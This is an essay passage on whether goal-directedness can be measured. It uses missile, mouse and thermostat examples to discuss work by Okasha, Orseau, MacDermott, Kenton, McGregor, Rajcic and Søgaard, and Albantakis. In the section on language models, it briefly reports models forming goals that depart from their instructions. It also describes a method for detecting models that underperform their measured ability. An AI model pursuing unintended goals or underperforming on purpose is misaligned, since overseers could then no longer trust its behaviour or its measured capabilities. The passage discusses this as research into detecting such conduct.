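Varella (2018), in *The Biology and Evolution of the Three Psychological Tendencies to Anthropomorphize*, describes anthropomorphism as a false-positive bias, a tendency to see a human body or mind where there is none. The cardboard triangle is a clear case, because it has no goal even by the behavioural definitions. If someone had nudged it off its path, it would have stayed there until a hand moved it back.

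The effect of such a bias on the evidence is easy to work out. Suppose people see a goal in a fraction *h* of the things that have one, and in a fraction *f* of the things that don't. When someone has the impression that a missile has a goal, this changes the odds that it has one as follows:

new odds = old odds × *h*/*f*.

Suppose a missile is as likely as not to have a goal, and people see goals in 95 per cent of the things that have them. If they also see goals in 10 per cent of the things that don't, then their seeing a goal in the missile raises the probability that it has one from 50 per cent to about 90. If they see goals in 90 per cent of the things that don't have them, the probability rises only to about 51. So a strong bias makes the impression nearly worthless as evidence, but it doesn't make it evidence that the missile has no goal. For that, people would have to see goals more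 often in things that lack them than in things that have them, and none of these experiments suggests that they do.

The case for the missile's goal can also rest on measurements rather than impressions. An engineer can put the missile in a wind tunnel, move a heat source and measure how the fins respond, which nobody could do with the triangle. The bias doesn't affect those measurements, but it may affect her further judgement that the behaviour she measured amounts to a goal, especially if she defends this by saying that the missile obviously has one and the marble obviously doesn't.

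The intuition that a missile obviously has no goal may be equally unreliable. The infants who needed to see a hand on the claw were responding to the presence of a person, and an adult may deny that a missile has goals because it is made of metal and has no face. If bias were enough to refute the claim that something has a goal, it would also cast doubt on whether cats and people have goals. The ethologist David McFarland did claim that even our belief in our own goals is a delusion produced by natural selection. But on Okasha's reading, he seems to have thought so because he didn't believe in mental representations, which is a separate argument.

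### Fact, bias or useful fiction?

Okasha considers three ways to understand a claim that an organism or process has a goal. The claim may state an objective fact, reflect an anthropomorphic bias, or be a heuristic that helps biologists think even though it isn't literally true. He doesn't defend one interpretation for all such claims, because biologists and philosophers make them for different purposes.

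Okasha is most sceptical about the broad notion of goal-directedness that Nagel and Mayr tried to define. Biologists seldom use the term "goal-directed", he says, and philosophers have applied it to growing embryos, migrating salmon, people writing articles, and engines. You can't learn how one of these works by studying the others. Perhaps they are alike only in that each strikes us as something a conscious agent might do or design. Okasha thinks the broad notion could still describe an objective fact if all these processes shared some internal feature, and his best candidate is a state that represents the goal and helps to bring it about.

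By that standard, the direct-wired missile has no goal, since nothing in it represents hitting an aircraft. A defender of the feedback theory could reply that a feedback loop is also an internal feature that goal-directed systems share. Okasha objects that feedback alone can't account for a salmon that swims towards a home stream that has dried up. The cat at the empty mousehole raised the same problem.

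With animals, the dispute is usually about whether they act on mental representations of their goals. Okasha tentatively accepts that some do. Scrub jays, for example, put off hiding food while other birds are watching. He argues that if inner representations cause much of what people do, our shared ancestry with some animals and our similar nervous systems give us reason to expect the same of them. Neither reason applies to missiles. He also thinks the charge of bias is fair when a mechanism nothing like a belief or desire turns out to explain the behaviour, as it did with the Portia spider. The charge would be just as fair against someone who said a one-rule missile wants to hit an aircraft.

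Okasha argues that treating organisms as agents is a useful heuristic for explaining how behaviour evolved. Biologists may say that worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers because they want the queen's offspring to be reared instead. Okasha doesn't think a bee really wants this. But treating the whole bee as an agent makes sense only if its traits mostly serve a single overall end, survival and reproduction. He calls this "unity of purpose". Most organisms have it to a high degree, so the fiction captures something real about them.

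An animal's behavior does not always serve its own goals. The liver fluke makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass every evening and clamp itself to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to eat it. The parasite needs to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle. A biologist who explained all of the ant's behavior by the ant's own goals would misunderstand why it climbs.

If we treat a missile as an agent trying to hit an aircraft, it can look as divided as the infected ant, even though engineers chose all its parts, which would seem to give it more unity of purpose than an ant has. Suppose the engineers add a timer that blows the missile up after thirty seconds, so that one that misses won't fall on a town. If the missile is still closing in on an aircraft when the time runs out, the timer stops it from getting there. The seeker and the timer fit together only as means to what the engineers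 wanted, which was to hit aircraft without endangering the people below.

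## Can goal-directedness be measured?

Dennett and Bennett both held that whether a system has a goal depends on how well the goal predicts or explains its behaviour, but neither gave a way to calculate this. Computer scientists have proposed several since 2018. A typical calculation compares what the system does with what a goal-seeker would probably do.

### Betting on an agent or a device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between Dennett's physical and intentional stances into something like a bet. One bettor assumes that the system is a "device", whose inputs determine its outputs by some rule. The other assumes that it is an "agent", which does whatever best serves some goal, apart from occasional slips. Before each move, both bettors state how probable they think each possible move is. If neither bettor has a head start,

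P(agent | behaviour) = *A*/(*A* + *D*),

where *A* is the probability that the agent hypothesis gave to the whole series of moves, and *D* is the probability that the device hypothesis gave to it.

In the experiments, a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. If the triangle is treated as a device, its next move depends only on its last move and what is in the square ahead. That makes 24 possible situations with four possible moves in each, so there are 4²⁴ possible rules, or more than 200 trillion. If it is treated as an agent, its goal is to reach a particular one of the four balloons, so there are only four possible goals.

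When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was about 940 times as probable under the agent hypothesis as under the device hypothesis. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, its path was more than 200 million times as probable under the device hypothesis. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent, because few paths reach that balloon.

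Another triangle headed for one balloon and then turned off towards another. If agents had to keep a single goal, the device hypothesis predicted this path better than the agent hypothesis did. Once Orseau and his co-authors allowed agents to change goals, the agent hypothesis predicted it much better. So the result depends on which kinds of agent the observer has thought of.

The same is true of a missile. Suppose a heat-seeking missile makes twenty turns, each to the left or right, and the last three take it towards a flare and away from the aircraft. An observer who knows the steering rule gives each turn a probability of 95 per cent. One who thinks the goal is to reach the aircraft gives the first seventeen turns the same probability, but the last three only 5 per cent each. *D* is then 19³, or 6,859, times *A*, and the missile is almost certainly a device. But if the observer gives equal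 weight to a second possible goal, reaching the strongest heat, the probability that the missile is an agent rises to about a third. Without the flare, and with reaching the aircraft as the only possible goal, that probability would have been 50 per cent.

Orseau and colleagues say a thermostat is on a "knife edge" for a similar reason, since "start heating when it is too cold" is about as simple as "keep the temperature near the setting". But simple reactions don't always favour the device hypothesis. One of the neural networks in the go-playing program AlphaGo can play well just by reacting to the position on the board. Describing its mechanism would take an enormous list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at go" is very short.

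### A score for the best-fitting goal

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed a score that can take any value from zero upwards. They measure how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. For each choice, they compute

ln *p* − ln(1/*n*),

where *n* is the number of options and *p* is the probability that the goal-based prediction gave to the option the system took. The score is the sum over all the choices, averaged over the different ways things may turn out. The prediction comes from an imagined goal-seeker, which may be good or bad at reaching the goal but is otherwise as random as possible. MacDermott and his co-authors use whichever level of skill fits the system best. If they don't know the goal, they also search for the one that gives the highest score.

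Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. It smells the cheese and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best-fitting goal-seeker does the same, so the average of ln *p* is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50.

Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, and the difference is 0.19.

| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Score |
|---|---|
| Always | 0.69 |
| 80 per cent of the time | 0.19 |
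| Half the time | 0 |
| 20 per cent of the time | 0.19 |
| Never | 0.69 |

MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives a mouse that always runs away from the cheese the same score as one that always gets it. They accept this because consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success, but they mention that anything that does worse than chance could get a negative score. Without that change, a torpedo with its rudder connected backwards counts as just as goal-directed towards ships as one that hits them.

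The score also grows with the number of choices. A missile that makes twenty perfectly predictable turns can score up to 13.9, and one with the same seeker that makes forty can score twice that. This makes sense if the score measures how much evidence of a goal the missile's behaviour provides, as MacDermott and his co-authors interpret it, rather than how much of a goal the missile has.

They tested the measure on a simulated walker that has to cross a windy grid without falling off a cliff. The more often the walker moved at random, the closer its score came to zero. Making the task easier by enlarging the goal also lowered the score. The best possible walker scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square and 16.8 when it was three squares long. With a larger goal, more ways of walking succeed, so success is weaker evidence that the walker is aiming at anything.

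When the computer searched for the best-fitting goal, the score stayed between about 32 and 35 whatever the size of the area. The walker always went to the nearest part of the area, so a smaller goal predicted its path better than the whole area did. Similarly, if engineers build a missile to hit any aircraft in a formation and it always hits the nearest, "hit the nearest aircraft" will score higher than the goal they intended.

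The marble in the bowl is a problem for this measure too. Pushed to the left or right of the bottom, it always rolls back. If this is treated as a choice between two directions, the marble scores 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse. One can object that a marble doesn't choose anything, but the formula includes no test for choice, so whoever applies it has to decide beforehand what counts as one.

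### A goal for every machine

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, asked which systems one can consistently treat as having goals and beliefs. They start from a full account of how a system would respond to any series of inputs. An observer then imagines surroundings that react to the system's actions and in which "success" sometimes occurs. These imagined surroundings represent both what the system supposedly believes about the world and what it supposedly wants. The interpretation is permissible if, in those surroundings,

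P(success at least once | this behaviour) ≥ P(success at least once | any other behaviour).

Any system's behaviour can be interpreted as the best way to get what it wants, given what it believes. For example, a stopped clock behaves perfectly if we imagine that it wants some reward and believes that it will lose all chance of it the moment its hands move. If a system always responds in the same way to the same inputs, we can choose beliefs and desires that make its actual behaviour the only best one. Many other interpretations are also permissible. We could say that a missile wants to reach the aircraft, that it wants to keep the heat straight ahead, or that it believes any other turn would be fatal.

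The attributed beliefs can be surprising, as in this example adapted from a more abstract one by McGregor and colleagues. Suppose a gun has two shots at a ship, needs only one hit, and can't detect whether the first shot hit. The first shot hits nine times out of ten, and the ship then drifts left. If it misses, the ship turns right. The best second shot is to the right, even though the ship is probably on the left, because a second hit would achieve nothing. An observer who assumes that the gun aims where it believes the ship is would conclude that it believes the ship is on the right. McGregor and colleagues show that one can always update such attributed beliefs by the ordinary rules of probability, as long as one also assumes at each step that the goal hasn't been achieved yet.

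McGregor and his co-authors note that their result challenges tests like that of Orseau and his co-authors, because behaving in the best way to achieve some goal doesn't distinguish agents from anything else. However, such tests can give simple goals more weight than contrived ones. In one version, a description that takes *L* bits gets a weight of 2^(−*L*), so each additional ten bits divide the weight by about a thousand. Describing a stopped clock as afraid to move its hands takes at least as many bits as "the hands stay still", and predicts nothing more. McGregor and his co-authors acknowledge that their own framework has no way to rank interpretations, which would be needed to say that a missile has a goal and a stopped clock doesn't.

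### Reversing the fins

A different kind of test changes the effects of a system's actions. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would behave differently if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse on ice, in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right and goes that way with probability *p*, but otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability *q*. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

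*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

With *p* = 0.75 and *q* = 0.9, this is 0.7, so right is the better choice. If the experimenter makes the ice so slippery that *p* = 0.25, the chance falls to 0.3, and left is better. A mouse that learns about the new ice and starts choosing left passes the test. In symbols, the test is whether

P(rule | *p* set to 0.75) ≠ P(rule | *p* set to 0.25),

where "rule" is how the mouse chooses.

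The experimenter can also find out the mouse's ultimate goal. Suppose that where the mouse ends up no longer affects whether it gets cheese. If it then stops adjusting to the ice, it was trying to reach that position only to get cheese.

If someone reverses the wiring of a heat-seeking missile's fins, so that a command to turn left makes it turn right, the missile in flight still sends the same commands. It turns away from the aircraft and so fails the test. But if its designers had known about the reversal, they would have reversed the connections from the seeker as well, and the missile would have homed normally. The missile and its designers, taken together, therefore pass the test.

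Kenton and colleagues argue that a thermostat isn't an agent by itself, because an existing one wouldn't adapt if the heater started to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would do this, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. Perry used almost the same example in 1917 to deny that a thermostat acts for the sake of its result. Kenton and colleagues agree with him about the device itself, but they conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

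Suppose a storm in a scrapyard happened to assemble a missile identical to one made in a factory. The storm's missile would fail the test even if we included the storm, because the storm would not have rewired the seeker to suit reversed fins. Since the two missiles are identical, the adaptability that the test finds in the factory case must be in the factory. A single bacterium might also fail, but over many generations natural selection could favour mutants that suited the new conditions. If natural selection counts as a creation process, bacteria pass in much the same way as factory-made missiles.

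Engineers could build a missile that tests its fins after launch by moving them slightly and measuring which way it turns. This missile would pass the reversed-wiring test by itself. But if hitting an aircraft no longer brought the aircraft down, the missile would still fly at it, whereas the designers would try something else. So the missile's goal could at most be to reach the aircraft, and bringing it down would be the designers' goal. Kenton and his co-authors point out that such results depend on what the observer includes. If the observer leaves out whether the aircraft comes down, reaching the aircraft will look like the designers' final goal too.

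MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom helped devise the mouse-on-ice test, criticise it for relying on labels. The observer must mark some variables, such as how slippery the ice is, as "mechanisms", but the test doesn't define the term. The same situation can therefore count as containing an agent with these labels but not without them. However, they concede that their own score covers only the conditions under which it was measured, and that changing those conditions might distinguish real goals from ones that merely happen to fit the behaviour.

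### This cheese, any cheese or something yellow

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective, partly because someone has to specify the goals. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It may want to eat the cheese now or save it for later. One can always add another detail to a goal, and if the detail makes no difference in the cases observed, both versions predict the behaviour equally well.

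Experiments can settle some of these questions. An observer can swap the cheese for a different kind, or tow a loudspeaker away from a silent ship to see which one a torpedo follows. But no series of experiments will rule out every more detailed version of the goal, so the observer has to stop testing at some point.

Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine a mouse in a grid with no cheese. Since no path leads to cheese, a mouse that wanders at random does as well as one that searches. They say the definition used by MacDermott and his co-authors is therefore too permissive, because all behaviour would count as equally directed towards cheese. But as Rajcic and Søgaard note, the score in this case is zero, so the wandering mouse doesn't count as directed towards cheese. The more serious problem is that a mouse searching hard for cheese also scores zero. So would Scheffler's cat at an empty mousehole,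 if catching a mouse were the only goal on the list. MacDermott and his co-authors can answer that a low score means a lack of evidence, not necessarily a lack of a goal. That is reasonable, but then we can't use the score to determine whether the cat has a goal.

Another objection is that the calculations of MacDermott and his co-authors treat everything except one agent as surroundings that don't plan a response. But a pilot turns because of what he expects the missile to do, and a sophisticated missile could take this into account. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that when two agents reason about each other, the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. In practice, one may be able to measure how goal-directed a missile is when it pursues a drone on a fixed course, but not when it pursues an experienced pilot.

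They conclude that these measures reveal only how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system. This seems too strong. A torpedo's speed depends on whether we measure it relative to the water or the seabed, but once we choose, it doesn't depend on who measures it. Similarly, two people who agree on the possible choices and goals will calculate the same score for a missile. The comparison is limited, because a simple rule converts one speed into the other, but nobody has a rule for converting a score for "reach the aircraft" into one for "reach the strongest heat".

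Looking inside a system may not reveal its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained other programs to tell from the networks' internal settings which task each had learned. These programs did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard think they failed because many different settings can serve the same goal, but admit that the programs may have been unsuited to the job. Sorting points into two groups is also a poor example of pursuing a goal.

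The other argument against looking inside is better. A mouse may learn to find cheese by looking for something yellow, and a complete description of its brain might then refer only to yellow things. Likewise, a full circuit diagram of a heat-seeking missile doesn't refer to aircraft. The goal of such a system may depend partly on what yellow or hot things usually are in its environment.

### Measuring language models

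Researchers want to measure goals in AI systems partly because a system with goals that nobody intended could be dangerous. MacDermott and colleagues warn against scoring a language model only on the text it produces. If producing a particular set of actions counts as a goal, anything that always produces those actions gets the highest possible score. Researchers have to measure the model against some effect of its text instead, such as whether a program it wrote runs.

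A model may also score low only because it lacks ability. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a 2025 method by Tom Everitt and colleagues that tries to separate ability from willingness. Everitt's team estimates a language model's abilities in controlled conditions, works out the best it could do on a larger task with those abilities, and compares this with what it does. If a model could solve 80 problems out of 100 but solves only 60, a lack of ability doesn't explain the shortfall of 20. Other researchers read the reasoning that models write out as they work. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this reasoning has shown models forming goals that depart from their instructions, but they consider reading it subjective and would rather watch how models behave in realistic simulations.

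The test with the mouse on ice is easier to apply to a language model than to a missile. Kenton and colleagues say that most systems that learn by trial and error don't count as agents once their training is over, because they would need retraining to adapt. But they also note that it is easy to tell a human that an action now has a different effect. One can also tell a language model, for instance, that a command that used to save a file now deletes it. If the model then stops using the command, it has adapted without retraining. This would show that it takes account of the command's effects, but it could be pursuing a goal that the user gave it a minute earlier.

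### Same score, different insides

Albantakis (2017), in *A Tale of Two Animats*, argues that a system's behaviour can't show whether a goal means anything to the system. She used "animats", simulated creatures controlled by networks of at most eight parts, including two sensors and two motors. Blocks fall one at a time, and the animat has to catch the small ones and avoid the large ones. Fifty populations each evolved by mutation and selection for 60,000 generations, and thirteen produced animats that never made a mistake.

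Some of these perfect animats had networks in which signals travel only forwards, from sensors to motors. In others, the inner parts also affect one another. A measure based on catching the right blocks gives both kinds the same score. Albantakis holds that only the second kind contains something with a boundary of its own. She uses integrated information (Φ), which is roughly the information a system would lose about its own past and future states if cut at its weakest point. In a network that runs only forwards, at least one part is unaffected by the rest, so Φ is zero. On her view, such a network is a series of switches that an onlooker chooses to treat as one thing, so it contains nothing that could have a goal.

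By this standard, a direct-wired missile can't have a goal of its own, because its feedback loop runs through the outside world. Its seeker affects its fins, but the fins affect the seeker only by turning the missile in the air. A tracking missile, however, estimates both the target's bearing and how fast the bearing is changing, and each estimate affects the next value of the other. If engineers used two linked circuits for these estimates, Φ could be above zero.

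The animats are good evidence that systems can be equally successful with different inner structures, but weaker evidence that structure of this kind gives a system goals. One of the perfect animats has only two inner parts that affect each other, and Albantakis says that at best they could distinguish "this way" from "that way" and "same" from "different". Nothing in them corresponds to blocks or to catching. Even if the two parts form a unit, it is hard to see why catching small blocks would be its goal. Albantakis chose that goal when she wrote the rule for which animats would survive.

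A high score also doesn't show whose goal it is. A soldier on the ground might steer one missile by radio while a seeker steers another along the same path to the same aircraft. The score that MacDermott and his co-authors propose would be the same for both missiles' turns, even though the soldier chose the turns in one case. Reversing the fins would reveal a difference, because the soldier would notice within seconds and start steering the other way. But the soldier is the one adapting, so the goal is no more the missile's than his radio's.
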